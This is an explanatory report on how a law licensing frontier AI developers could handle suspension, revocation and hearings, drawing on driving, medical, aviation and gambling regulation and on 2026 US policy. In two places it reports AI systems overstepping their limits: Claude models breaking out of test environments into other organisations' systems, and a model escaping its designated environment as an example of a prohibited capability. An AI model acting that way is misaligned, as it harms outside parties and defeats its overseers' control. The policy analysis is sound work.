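# Suspending or revoking a frontier AI developer's licence: graduated sanctions and hearing rights

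## What suspension and revocation are, and the state of AI licensing

A licence is official permission to do something that would be unlawful without it. States license drivers, doctors, airlines, casinos and many others, mostly where a careless or dishonest practitioner can seriously harm people who had no way of judging the risk. The applicant passes some test, gets the licence and keeps it on conditions. If the holder breaks the conditions or turns out to be dangerous, the authority can suspend the licence, which removes the permission for a time, or revoke it, which ends the permission. In most licensing systems these are the two strongest sanctions, and the holder has some right to a hearing in either case.

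Since 2023, politicians, researchers and some AI executives have proposed licensing the companies that build the most capable AI models. As of December 2026, no country appears to license them by statute. A legislature that wanted to would have to decide what the authority may do to a licence after granting it. It could borrow rules from older licensing systems, such as the one for drivers, but it is less clear how well they would fit AI. A driver who loses a licence and obeys the order stops being a danger on the road, but copies of an AI company's model can keep running on other people's computers even after the company loses its licence and obeys the order.

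### The sanctions and the hearing

A suspended licence still exists, but the holder may not use it until a set period ends or the holder meets a condition, such as retraining or passing an inspection. The return of permission is called reinstatement. Revocation ends the licence, so the former holder has to apply again, usually with the old misconduct on file. Some laws impose a waiting period or bar a new application altogether.

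Refusing to renew a licence has nearly the same effect as revoking it. Many licences run for a fixed term, after which the authority can decline to grant another. The holder is then applying for a new licence rather than defending an existing one, which tends to make refusal easier for the authority than revocation. US federal law gives the holder some protection. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute on how federal agencies must act, a licence for a continuing activity does not expire while the agency is still considering a timely renewal application. A fine leaves the licence in force, so it can punish past conduct but cannot by itself stop a continuing danger.

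A suspension can be a precaution or a punishment. If a surgeon's patients have been dying at an unusual rate, the regulator may stop the operations while it finds out whether the cause is the surgeon, the hospital or bad luck. This precautionary suspension implies no finding of fault, and it should end once the regulator has established the facts or the danger has passed. If the regulator has already established that the surgeon operated drunk, it may take the licence away for six months as a punishment, the length of which should fit the fault. A precautionary suspension that lasts a year can hurt the holder as much as any punishment, without anyone having proved anything. This risk is greatest with an emergency suspension, which takes effect before any full hearing because the authority thinks delay is too dangerous.

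Anthropic has already reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). When such a report arrives, an outside authority would probably not know whether the fault lay in the model, the test set-up or the instructions staff had given, so it would have grounds for a precaution at most.

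Due process is the American term for the notice, reasons and chance to answer that the state owes people before, or soon after, it takes something away from them. The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution require it when the government deprives someone of life, liberty or property, and American courts have long applied that protection to licences people already hold. Other legal systems have similar rules under names such as natural justice. How full the hearing must be, and whether it must come before the government acts, depends on what the licence holder stands to lose and how urgent the danger is.

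### Developers, models and weights

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank in Washington, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day. By that definition, an unchanged model can lose its frontier status when newer models surpass it. The Center places OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly ahead in the United States, and also includes Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in the field.

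Training produces a very large set of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. With a hosted model, the weights stay on servers that the developer or its cloud partner controls, and users send requests over a network. The developer can switch this service off. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and run. It can later take down its own copy but cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded.

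### The proposals of 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to take the licence away. That September, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Democrat and senior Republican, published a framework that proposed an independent body to license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. Developers would have to manage risks, test models before release and report incidents as conditions of the licence. Congress did not enact the framework.

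The researchers who made the most detailed case for licensing were also the most cautious. *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, summarises a 2023 paper they wrote with a larger group that included staff from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. They gave three reasons why frontier models are hard to regulate. First, dangerous capabilities can appear without warning and go unnoticed until someone tests for them. Second, developers cannot reliably make a model behave as they intend, and users find ways around the safeguards. Third, a model costs far more to train than to run, so many more people could misuse a stolen or published model than could build one. They concluded that self-regulation would probably not be enough and that governments might need to license the deployment of frontier models, and perhaps their development too. They left open whether licensing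 was "both warranted and feasible right now".

All three of their reasons bear on suspension. If a capability can surface months after release, an authority that checks a model only when it grants permission will miss it and will need some power to act later. Using that power may come too late if the weights have already spread.

### The order of June 2026 and the clearance of GPT-5.6

The US government returned to the subject in 2026, after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. Tech Policy Press reported that some officials talked publicly of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines before sale. But the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directed several agencies to design a voluntary framework. The director of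 the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and developers could give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. A clause in the order provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

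That clause only stops officials from treating this section of the order as a basis for licensing. It cannot stop Congress from passing a licensing law, and a separate clause preserves any authority agencies already hold under other laws. On 12 June the Commerce Department used one such authority, export control, in an order that led Anthropic to take two of its models offline.

Two weeks later, the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios called this the first such request to an American company before a launch (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). A source told Axios that the reason was GPT-5.6's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI agreed. It sent the government names of customers, and the government responded with feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees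 to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). OpenAI said publicly that it was acting at the government's request and that such a process should not become the "long-term default".

The limited preview lasted about two weeks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body inside the Commerce Department, examined the model while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions, and on 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the go-ahead (*Scoop*, 2026). OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. Altman described the talks with the commerce and treasury secretaries as a "collaborative back and forth" (Fortune, 2026).

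A White House official told Axios that this was not licensing: "No such permission is required or granted." On the strict definition the official was right, because nothing in the June order would have made it unlawful for OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 without asking. The Center for American Progress replies that the order against Anthropic had shown every developer the possible consequences of refusing, and that the government now decides in practice what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. It calls the result de facto licensing. Some people with no tie to the Center have used similar terms. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab spoke to Fortune of a "backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, of an "informal" one.

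The Center's account of OpenAI's motives is an inference. Axios's source said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, so fear of the same treatment cannot explain all of the cooperation. That fear may still explain why OpenAI accepted a limit it openly disliked.

The arrangement's lack of safeguards matters more than what it is called. For two weeks the government had something close to a precautionary suspension of GPT-5.6, with no published grounds, no time limit and nobody to hear an objection. Critics told Roytburg and Nolan that without published criteria or an appeal, officials could favour one company over another and leave the loser with no legal recourse. The June order's closing provisions also rule out any right enforceable in court, so a developer cannot sue under it. Agencies reportedly finished the voluntary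 framework in early August, and the administration declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress would keep a power of suspension but add due process. It wants Congress to consider granting the president a clear, temporary ability to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override.

### The White House Accord

The administration next relied on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. (xAI belongs to SpaceX, which later statements name as the signatory.) As Mascellino described the terms, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have internal controls on their models' capabilities and behaviour, an internal team to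 check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor to assess them, and an independent board committee to oversee this work and see that problems get fixed.

The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as industry self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws or regulations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it and told reporters it was only "a start".

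The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same day, according to the White House statement carried by The Jerusalem Post in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. A company that misses a deadline may embarrass itself, but the Accord gives it no permission that anyone could suspend. The four layers would make plausible licence conditions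 if Congress decided to introduce a licence.

### Bills, state laws and other countries

Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor of the House of Representatives by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would set requirements that vary with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

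The bill that comes closest to a full licensing system is also the most drastic. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it in September. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, advanced AI development would pause until a new federal regulator had rules and a process for reviewing models. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, who considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. In November the Democrats won a majority, and Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reported that the bill was gaining support, though it was unclear whether moderate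 Democrats would back it. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The president, who has resisted such rules, could also veto it.

American states have passed laws that require disclosure but not a licence. California's Senate Bill 53 lets frontier developers design their own ways of managing risk, makes them disclose what they do, and gives public bodies the means to check. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) says this approach has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The European Union's AI Act doesn't require a licence either. Developers of the largest general-purpose models can begin without permission, but they must notify the European Commission and reduce the risks. The Commission can ask them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine them if they don't.

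China has the nearest thing to a licence. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Chinese law treats this as registration, but in practice companies have waited for it to go through before launching, so it works much like a permit. The measures also let officials order a provider to suspend its service if a violation is serious or the provider refuses to correct it. They apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a company that trains a model for internal use, however capable the model is.

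## How driving, medicine, aviation and gambling use each sanction

Regulators of driving, medicine, aviation and gambling have had decades to settle who may withdraw a licence, on what evidence and for how long, and how the holder can get it back. Drivers and doctors hold their licences as individuals, but aviation and gambling regulators also license companies, so their rules are closer to what a frontier AI developer would face.

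### Driving

An American arrested for drink-driving usually faces two proceedings over the same licence. The state's motor vehicle agency suspends the licence if the driver failed or refused an alcohol test, and a criminal court suspends it after a conviction. The details vary by state, and Ohio's are a fair example.

In Ohio the arresting officer serves the first suspension on behalf of the registrar of motor vehicles, and it takes effect immediately. Under the Ohio Revised Code it lasts 90 days for a first failed test and a year for a first refusal. The driver appears in court on the criminal charge within five days and can challenge the suspension then or in the following 30 days, but it stays in force during the challenge. The judge considers only a few points, such as whether the officer had reasonable grounds for the arrest and whether the driver failed or refused the test. An acquittal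 on the criminal charge does not lift the suspension. After a conviction the court imposes its own suspension, of one to three years for a first offence, and subtracts the time the driver has already served. When the period ends, the driver pays a fee and gets the licence back.

The first suspension can be this fast because a breath test or an officer's signed form is enough to establish the grounds for it. An AI law could copy it where the grounds are just as plain, such as when a developer refuses to let inspectors in. It is much harder to establish quickly whether a model is too dangerous to run.

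In Britain, courts impose temporary driving bans. Under the Road Traffic Offenders Act 1988, a court disqualifies a drink-driver for at least 12 months, or at least three years for a second such offence within ten years. A driver who collects 12 penalty points in three years is normally banned for at least six months. A ban of 56 days or more also ends the licence, so the driver has to apply for a new one afterwards. A driver with a long ban can ask the court to lift it early, but only after at least two years.

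Officials can also end a driving licence without going to court. Under section 93 of the *Road Traffic Act 1988*, the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA), acting for the transport secretary, revokes the licences of people who are no longer medically fit to drive. The transport secretary must be "satisfied on inquiry" that the holder has a disability that would have required the refusal of a new application. Disability here includes disease and the persistent misuse of drugs or alcohol. The DVLA need only give written notice, and the driver has no right to a hearing first.

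In *Golding v Secretary of State for Transport*, a judgment held by The National Archives, a driver lost his licence before he had a hearing. The police sent the DVLA a form about a possible disability, with 30 pages of incident log from the early hours of 24 December 2011. The secretary of state revoked the licence on medical grounds on 13 February 2012, and magistrates later heard and dismissed the driver's appeal. Drivers in England and Wales have six months to bring such an appeal, according to the law firm Reeds. A driver who recovers can apply for a licence again, so a medical revocation may keep someone off the road for less time than a court's ban.

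Britain may adopt something like the American administrative suspension. In *Proposed changes to penalties for motoring offences* (2026), the Department for Transport asked for views on drink- and drug-driving law. According to the law firm Ashtons Legal, one idea is to suspend suspects' licences until they appear in court or plead guilty. The consultation closed on 31 March 2026, and in July the Welsh Government (2026) still listed the responses as under review.

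### Medicine

To practise, a British doctor must be on a register kept by the General Medical Council (GMC). The GMC also investigates complaints, but it must take a case to a tribunal to have a doctor suspended or struck off for misconduct. The Medical Practitioners Tribunal Service arranges these tribunals. The service is formally part of the GMC, but its tribunals make their decisions separately from the investigators.

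While an investigation is running, a tribunal can suspend a doctor or impose conditions on their practice for up to 18 months. Under section 41A of the *Medical Act 1983*, it must be satisfied that the order is necessary to protect the public, or is otherwise in the public interest or the doctor's own. It need not find that the doctor did anything wrong. The doctor must have a chance to appear and argue against the order before the tribunal makes it. A tribunal must review the order within six months, and then at least every six months. The doctor can ask for an earlier review once three months have passed since the last one. To extend the order beyond its original term, the GMC must apply to a court, which can add up to 12 months at a time and can also end the suspension.

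The threshold for the GMC to refer a doctor to an interim orders tribunal is lower than the threshold for the tribunal to impose an order. The High Court confirmed this when it refused an application from a doctor who had challenged the GMC's decision to send her back to a tribunal (Fitness to Practise News, 2026, *High Court clarifies threshold for GMC interim orders referrals*).

After a full hearing, the tribunal decides whether the doctor's fitness to practise is impaired. If it is, section 35D, in *Part V Fitness to Practise and Medical Ethics* (2015), allows the tribunal to impose conditions for up to three years, suspend the doctor for up to 12 months, or erase the doctor from the register, the medical form of revocation. The tribunal cannot erase a doctor over ill health or poor English alone. At a later review, another tribunal can extend the suspension by up to 12 months at a time,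 or replace it with conditions or erasure. In health and language cases, it can make the suspension indefinite after two years. An erased doctor must wait five years before applying to return.

An interim suspension can last 18 months, even though a tribunal can suspend for at most 12 months at the full hearing. The 18-month limit does little to prevent long interim suspensions, so the main protection against them is the six-monthly review.

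Another delay follows the tribunal's final decision. The doctor has 28 days to appeal, and the suspension normally starts only when that time has run out or the appeal has failed. A tribunal that thinks the doctor too dangerous to work in the meantime can add an immediate suspension. *The Interaction Between Punitive and Protective Suspension Orders for UK Doctors* (2026) describes a doctor who received both a two-month suspension and an immediate suspension in June 2022. She won her appeal in March 2023, by which time she had been suspended for nine months.

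That paper examined whether immediate suspensions put doctors off appealing. It covered 207 suspensions imposed by tribunals from 2020 to 2022, 56 of them with an immediate suspension. Doctors appealed in four of those 56 cases and in five of the other 151, a slightly higher rate for immediate suspensions but not a statistically significant difference. The paper treated this as evidence against a deterrent effect. Nine appeals are too few to settle the matter, particularly as tribunals add immediate suspensions more often to long suspensions, which give a doctor more reason to appeal. The data on length are clearer, with doctors spending more than 12 months in total off the register in 38 of the 207 cases.

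A dentist brought the same problem to the courts, under rules nearly identical to the doctors'. He had been suspended for nine months and had already spent five months under an immediate suspension while he appealed. The High Court rejected his appeal but counted the five months towards the nine, because the judge thought that not doing so was "in effect a punishment for appealing". The Court of Appeal reversed that part of the ruling, holding that the two suspensions had different purposes and that any unfairness was for Parliament to fix. Ohio's legislature settled in advance whether such time counts for drivers, and an AI licensing law could do the same in one sentence.

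The British rules may soon change. On 3 December 2026 the Department of Health and Social Care opened its *Reconsultation on reforming the General Medical Council's legislative framework* (2026), which runs until 11 February 2027. An earlier draft would have let a panel impose an urgent interim measure without waiting for the doctor's side. It would also have let the GMC and its overseer, the Professional Standards Authority, appeal against interim decisions. Medical Protection, which defends doctors, objected in *Reforming the GMC* that such appeals would prolong a stressful process before anyone had established the facts.

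American state medical boards generally make both the emergency and the final decisions themselves. In Ohio, two designated board members must first conclude that there is clear and convincing evidence of a violation and that the doctor's continued practice presents a danger of immediate and serious harm. At least six of the other members must then vote for a summary suspension, the American term for an emergency suspension. If the doctor asks for a hearing, the board must schedule it for between seven and fifteen days later. The suspension lapses if the board takes too long to issue its final order after the hearing. The same board can revoke the licence, even permanently, whereas courts usually disbar American lawyers.

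### The US federal rule, and aviation

State law governs American drivers and doctors. A federal licence for AI developers would instead come under section 558(c) of title 5 of the US Code, part of the Administrative Procedure Act, unless Congress wrote a different rule. Before an agency starts proceedings to suspend or revoke a licence, it must give the holder written notice of the facts or conduct that may justify the action, and an opportunity to "demonstrate or achieve compliance with all lawful requirements". The holder can therefore keep the licence by showing that there was no breach or by correcting it.

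Neither duty applies in cases of wilfulness, or where "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". ATF, the federal agency that licenses explosives dealers, applies the rule in its regulation *Opportunity for compliance*, under which it normally tells a dealer why it is considering revocation and allows 15 days for a response. An official skipping this step because of wilfulness or the public interest must allege that ground in the revocation notice.

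Section 558(c) would probably give a second chance to a developer that filed a safety report late, but probably not to one whose model was helping people break into hospital networks, because the safety exception would apply. The clause sets no deadline for a hearing after an urgent suspension, when a deadline matters most, so the licence holder has to rely on other law for one.

Congress has set such deadlines for aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues certificates to pilots, airlines and aircraft manufacturers, among others. Under section 44709 of title 49 (also on govinfo), the FAA's Administrator can amend, suspend or revoke any part of a certificate after an inspection or other investigation. The main test for all three actions is whether safety and the public interest require them. The section sets no maximum length for a suspension and does not reserve revocation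 for more serious cases, so the choice is largely the FAA's.

The FAA must always tell the holder its reasons and, except in emergencies, must hear the holder's answer before acting. The holder can then appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal agency. According to the NTSB's *How to file an Appeal*, the holder has 20 days to appeal, and a timely appeal postpones the FAA's order. The Board does not have to accept the FAA's findings of fact, and it can reverse the order or replace a suspension or revocation with a fine. The holder can then challenge the Board's decision in court, as can the FAA if it thinks the decision would seriously hamper its work.

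In an emergency, the FAA can make its order effective immediately by advising the Board that safety requires it. The holder must surrender the certificate and has 10 days to appeal, according to the NTSB guide *How to file Emergency Appeals*. A holder who disputes that there is an emergency can ask the Board to review that question within 48 hours of receiving the order, and the Board has five days to answer. If it finds no emergency, the order goes on hold. The Board must issue its final decision on the appeal within 60 days of the filing.

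Congress added the five-day review in April 2000, after the FAA's long dispute with Bob Hoover, a famous airshow pilot. Before then, an emergency order stayed in force until the Board had decided the whole appeal. AVweb's *The "Hoover Dam"* reported that 24 certificate holders asked for the review in its first six months and none won a stay, and it judged the reform ineffective. That count could mean that the FAA chose its emergencies well or that the Board was too ready to believe it. Under the FAA's rule in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, a pilot whose certificate the FAA revokes over certain drug convictions cannot petition for the review.

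The FAA can also use its emergency power to revoke a certificate. It issued an emergency order revoking Michael Gorman's commercial pilot certificate after finding that he had deliberately broken its rules. The Board upheld the order before the case reached Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's court. A pilot whose certificate is revoked normally has to wait a year before applying for a new one and must qualify again.

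### Gambling

The Gambling Commission licenses gambling businesses in Great Britain, from single arcades to large online operators. Under the *Gambling Act 2005*, it normally begins by opening a review. It must notify the operator, which can then put its case. After the review, the Commission can issue a warning, add or change licence conditions, impose a fine, or suspend or revoke the licence. The 2024 entries in its public register of sanctions include the revocation of one person's individual licence and a fine and warning for Jungle X UK, an operator.

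The Commission can suspend or revoke a licence on the same four main grounds: the operator has run its business in a way that conflicts with the aims of the Act, has breached a licence condition, has failed to cooperate with the review, or is unsuitable to hold a licence. The Commission can impose an interim suspension as soon as it decides to open a review, if it suspects that one of these grounds may apply. It can revoke the licence only if it has completed the review and thinks that one of them does apply.

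The Act sets no maximum length for a suspension. The Commission must name either a period or an event that will end it, and that event can be a notice from the Commission. The Commission can also keep the licence in force for limited purposes, such as covering gaming machines that the operator supplied before the suspension. An AI regulator might want the same flexibility if, for example, hospitals already relied on a developer's model.

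An operator that objects to an interim suspension can ask for a hearing before a panel of Commissioners. In its *Licensing, Compliance and Enforcement Policy*, the Gambling Commission promises to list the hearing "as soon as reasonably practicable". Most respondents to the consultation agreed with this wording, but some asked how soon that was, whether the suspension would stay in force during the challenge, and how fair it could be to appeal to the body that had made the decision. The Commission replied that Commissioners are not its employees and that different people would hear the challenge. It did not set a deadline, so a business that loses most of its income on the first day of a suspension relies on the Commission's goodwill for a prompt hearing. An operator can also appeal to the independent First-tier Tribunal. A revocation normally does not take effect while that appeal is pending,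 but the Commission can direct that it take effect immediately.

Some withdrawals are largely administrative. The Gambling Commission's list of delegated powers allows a director or head of function to suspend a licence because the operator failed to report a change of circumstances. If an operator does not pay its annual fee, the Commission must revoke the licence unless it attributes the failure to administrative error. The tax authority can also direct the Commission to suspend, reinstate or revoke a licence over unpaid gambling duties.

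### Who suspends and who revokes

Most of these systems depart from a division of labour in which officials suspend quickly and a more independent body ends the licence later. American drink-driving law fits the first half, since an officer can suspend at the roadside, and the disbarment of American lawyers fits the second. But British doctors go before a tribunal even for an interim suspension, and the FAA, the Gambling Commission and Ohio's medical board each decide on both suspension and revocation. British driving law comes close to reversing the pattern, with judges imposing the temporary bans and an agency ending licences by letter.

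In all four fields the licence holder can eventually appeal to someone outside the authority that acted. The important difference is whether the sanction takes effect before then. A doctor's erasure, an ordinary FAA revocation and most gambling revocations are on hold during an appeal, unless the authority or tribunal decides that the danger is too great. A DVLA medical revocation takes effect before any appeal is heard, which is easier to accept because the driver can apply again after recovering and the notice contains no accusation of misconduct.

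A legislator drafting an AI licence could therefore find a precedent for almost any choice of who revokes it. These fields offer less support for letting a contested revocation take effect before any outside review, unless the authority can point to an urgent danger. The table compares the main rules, using Ohio to represent the American states.

| Field and sanction | Ground | Who orders it | Length | Hearing | Way back |
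|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US driving: administrative suspension | Failed or refused alcohol test | Police officer, for the registrar | First time: 90 days (failure) or 1 year (refusal) | Afterwards, in court; first appearance within 5 days | Period ends; driver pays a fee |
| US driving: court suspension | Drink-driving conviction | Court | First offence: 1 to 3 years | Before, in the criminal case | Period ends; driver pays a fee |
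| British driving: disqualification | Conviction or 12 penalty points | Court | At least 12 months for drink-driving; normally at least 6 for points | Before, in the criminal case | New licence after the ban |
| British driving: medical revocation | Medically unfit to drive | DVLA | Until fit to drive | Afterwards; 6 months to appeal to magistrates | New application |
| British medicine: interim suspension | Protection of the public, or the public's or doctor's interest | Tribunal | Up to 18 months; a court can add 12 at a time | Before; reviews at least every 6 months | Order expires, or a tribunal or court ends it |
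| British medicine: suspension | Impaired fitness to practise | Tribunal | Up to 12 months, extendable at review | Before; 28 days to appeal | Period ends, often after a review |
| British medicine: erasure | Impaired fitness, except health and language cases | Tribunal | No end date | Before; 28 days to appeal | Application after 5 years |
| US medicine: summary suspension | Clear evidence of a violation and danger of immediate, serious harm | State medical board | Until the board's final order | 7 to 15 days after the doctor asks | Depends on the final order |
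| US aviation: ordinary suspension or revocation | Safety and the public interest | FAA | No statutory maximum for suspension | Before; 20 days to appeal to the NTSB, which postpones the order | Suspension ends; after revocation, pilots normally wait 1 year to apply |
| US aviation: emergency order | The same, plus a need for immediate effect | FAA | As above | Afterwards; NTSB has 5 days on the emergency and 60 on the appeal | As above |
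| British gambling: interim suspension | Suspicion that a listed ground may apply | Gambling Commission | Set period or event; no maximum | Afterwards, before a panel of Commissioners; no fixed deadline | Period ends or event occurs |
| British gambling: revocation after review | Commission thinks a listed ground applies | Gambling Commission | Permanent | Before, during the review; then appeal to a tribunal | New application |

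## Deciding what a frontier AI licence covers

Suspending a licence takes away only the permission that the licence gave. An AI company that loses its permission to release models, for example, can still train them. A legislature therefore has to decide what to license before it can say much about sanctions. It could license the company, the large computing cluster used for training, each training run, the release of each model, the use of models inside the company, or the outside auditor of the company's work. One law could combine several of these.

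The table assumes that the licence covers nothing else and that the holder obeys the order.

| What the law licenses | What a suspension would stop | What it would leave running |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Whatever the law reserves for licensed companies, which could include training, selling and running every model | Copies of its models that other people hold |
| The computing cluster | Large-scale AI work at that site, including work by other tenants | The developer's work at other sites |
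| The training run | Further training of that model | Every finished model, and any use of the half-trained one |
| The release of a model | The public service for that model, or further publication of its weights | The company's own use of it, its other models, and copies already downloaded |
| Internal use of a model | Use of that model by the company's staff and automated systems | The public service, if the company has released the model |
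| The outside auditor | The auditor's work for all its clients | Every client's models |

A law that licensed only the release of models would not cover testing, which can also cause harm. Anthropic's Claude models broke into other organisations' systems from test environments, and a company can run such tests without releasing anything. If those models had still been unreleased, the authority would have had nothing to suspend under such a law. Licensing release does have some appeal, because most people encounter a model only after its release. Release is also what the US government controlled in practice when it asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6.

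A cluster licence suits faults in the site, such as poor security. Suspending or revoking it is a clumsy way to punish a developer, because many developers rent their computing from companies like Microsoft, Google and Amazon, whose other customers would suffer too.

### Licences for each stage of development

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024), an article in the legal magazine Lawfare, was an early proposal for licensing several of these things. Smith, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, divided frontier AI development into three stages: assembling the hardware, training the model and deploying it. In his main example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres where OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI would need a second licence to train a frontier model in one of them, and a third to offer the model to customers.

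Smith also considered two simpler designs. In one, the developer gets a single licence before work begins and must meet conditions throughout training and deployment to keep it. In the other, the developer needs a licence only to deploy, but must then show that it trained the model safely and securely. Smith pointed out that with only a deployment licence, a foreign government could steal the weights from a badly protected cluster during training; refusing the licence afterwards would not recover them.

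Three separate licences would let an authority act on one stage without affecting the others. For example, it could stop OpenAI from training its next model while customers went on using the current one. But if the third licence covers only use by customers, OpenAI could finish training a model and use it internally for months without needing that licence.

ControlAI, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, also proposes three licences in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, but divides them differently. Developers would need a training licence for any model that takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetical steps) to train. Cloud providers and data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ of these operations a second would need a compute licence, and would have to track their hardware and know who their customers were. Companies that build applications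 on a licensed model would need an application licence, which they would get automatically if they did not significantly increase the model's capabilities.

The two computing thresholds are far apart. A data centre running at 10¹⁷ operations a second would need more than three years to perform 10²⁵ operations. The compute licence would therefore cover many sites that could not train a frontier model on their own in a reasonable time. Covering them might help catch a developer who spread one training run over several sites, but the regulator would have a great many data centres to supervise.

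Revoking a training licence does not affect a finished model, which needs no more training. ControlAI deals with this by giving the regulator separate powers. A safety board could order the shutdown of a model or application. If a developer built a model with a prohibited capability, such as escaping from its designated environment, the regulator could delete the developer's systems as well as revoke its licences. Deletion is harder to reverse than revocation, because a regulator can restore a model it deleted by mistake only if somebody kept a copy.

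### The FRONTIER Act's licence for verifiers

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) does not license developers. Its sponsors drew it from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The Act applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times ControlAI's threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning and other substantial changes by the developer.

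Any company that trains such a model would have to publish a report on it at release and tell the government about serious safety incidents, normally within 72 hours. A "large" developer would also have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, hire an auditor every year, and regularly report to the government on the risks of using its models internally. A developer counts as large if, over the previous 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It counts as "very large" if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the same period. A very large developer would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

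A developer needs a verifier only if it meets both financial tests, so a company that spent $20 billion on AI but earned only $1 billion would not need one. A company that trained a frontier model and sold nothing would not count as large unless its affiliates had enough revenue, even though outsiders know little about a company that keeps its best model to itself. In adjusting the computing threshold, the Under Secretary must consider improvements in algorithms, which let developers get the same capability from less computing, yet may only raise the threshold.

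One part of the bill resembles a licence for developers but only requires them to register. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement contains only details such as the company's name, offices, main owners and contacts, and the bill does not let the Under Secretary reject or withdraw it because a model is dangerous. The penalty for operating without a statement is $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year, which is little for a company that has spent at least a billion dollars on AI.

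The real licence belongs to the verifier. It would assess whether the developer's precautions were adequate, with access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at least every six months. The Under Secretary would have to write regulations listing the findings that require revocation of a verifier's licence. The list must include at least these:

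- The plan that the verifier submitted to get its licence is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The verifier departs from that plan in a way that materially impairs its work.
- A material change compromises its independence from the AI industry.
- Models that it verified fail to reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation.
- Technological change has made its methods obsolete.
- It has failed to comply with its duties under the Act's section on verification.

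A verifier has a defence to the fourth finding if it reported the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems. But a careful verifier could still lose its licence if a model turns out to have a dangerous capability that no test had revealed, because the bill contains no defence for a verifier that used the best methods of the time. Anderljung and colleagues warned about this kind of surprise in 2023.

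The bill does not list suspension as a step before revocation. Read literally, the last finding would require revocation even if the verifier had only submitted a report late. The regulations must also say when a verifier has to take corrective action, so the Under Secretary might create a milder step there. A verifier's licence would also be a federal licence, so its holder would usually get the chance to comply that section 558(c) provides before losing it.

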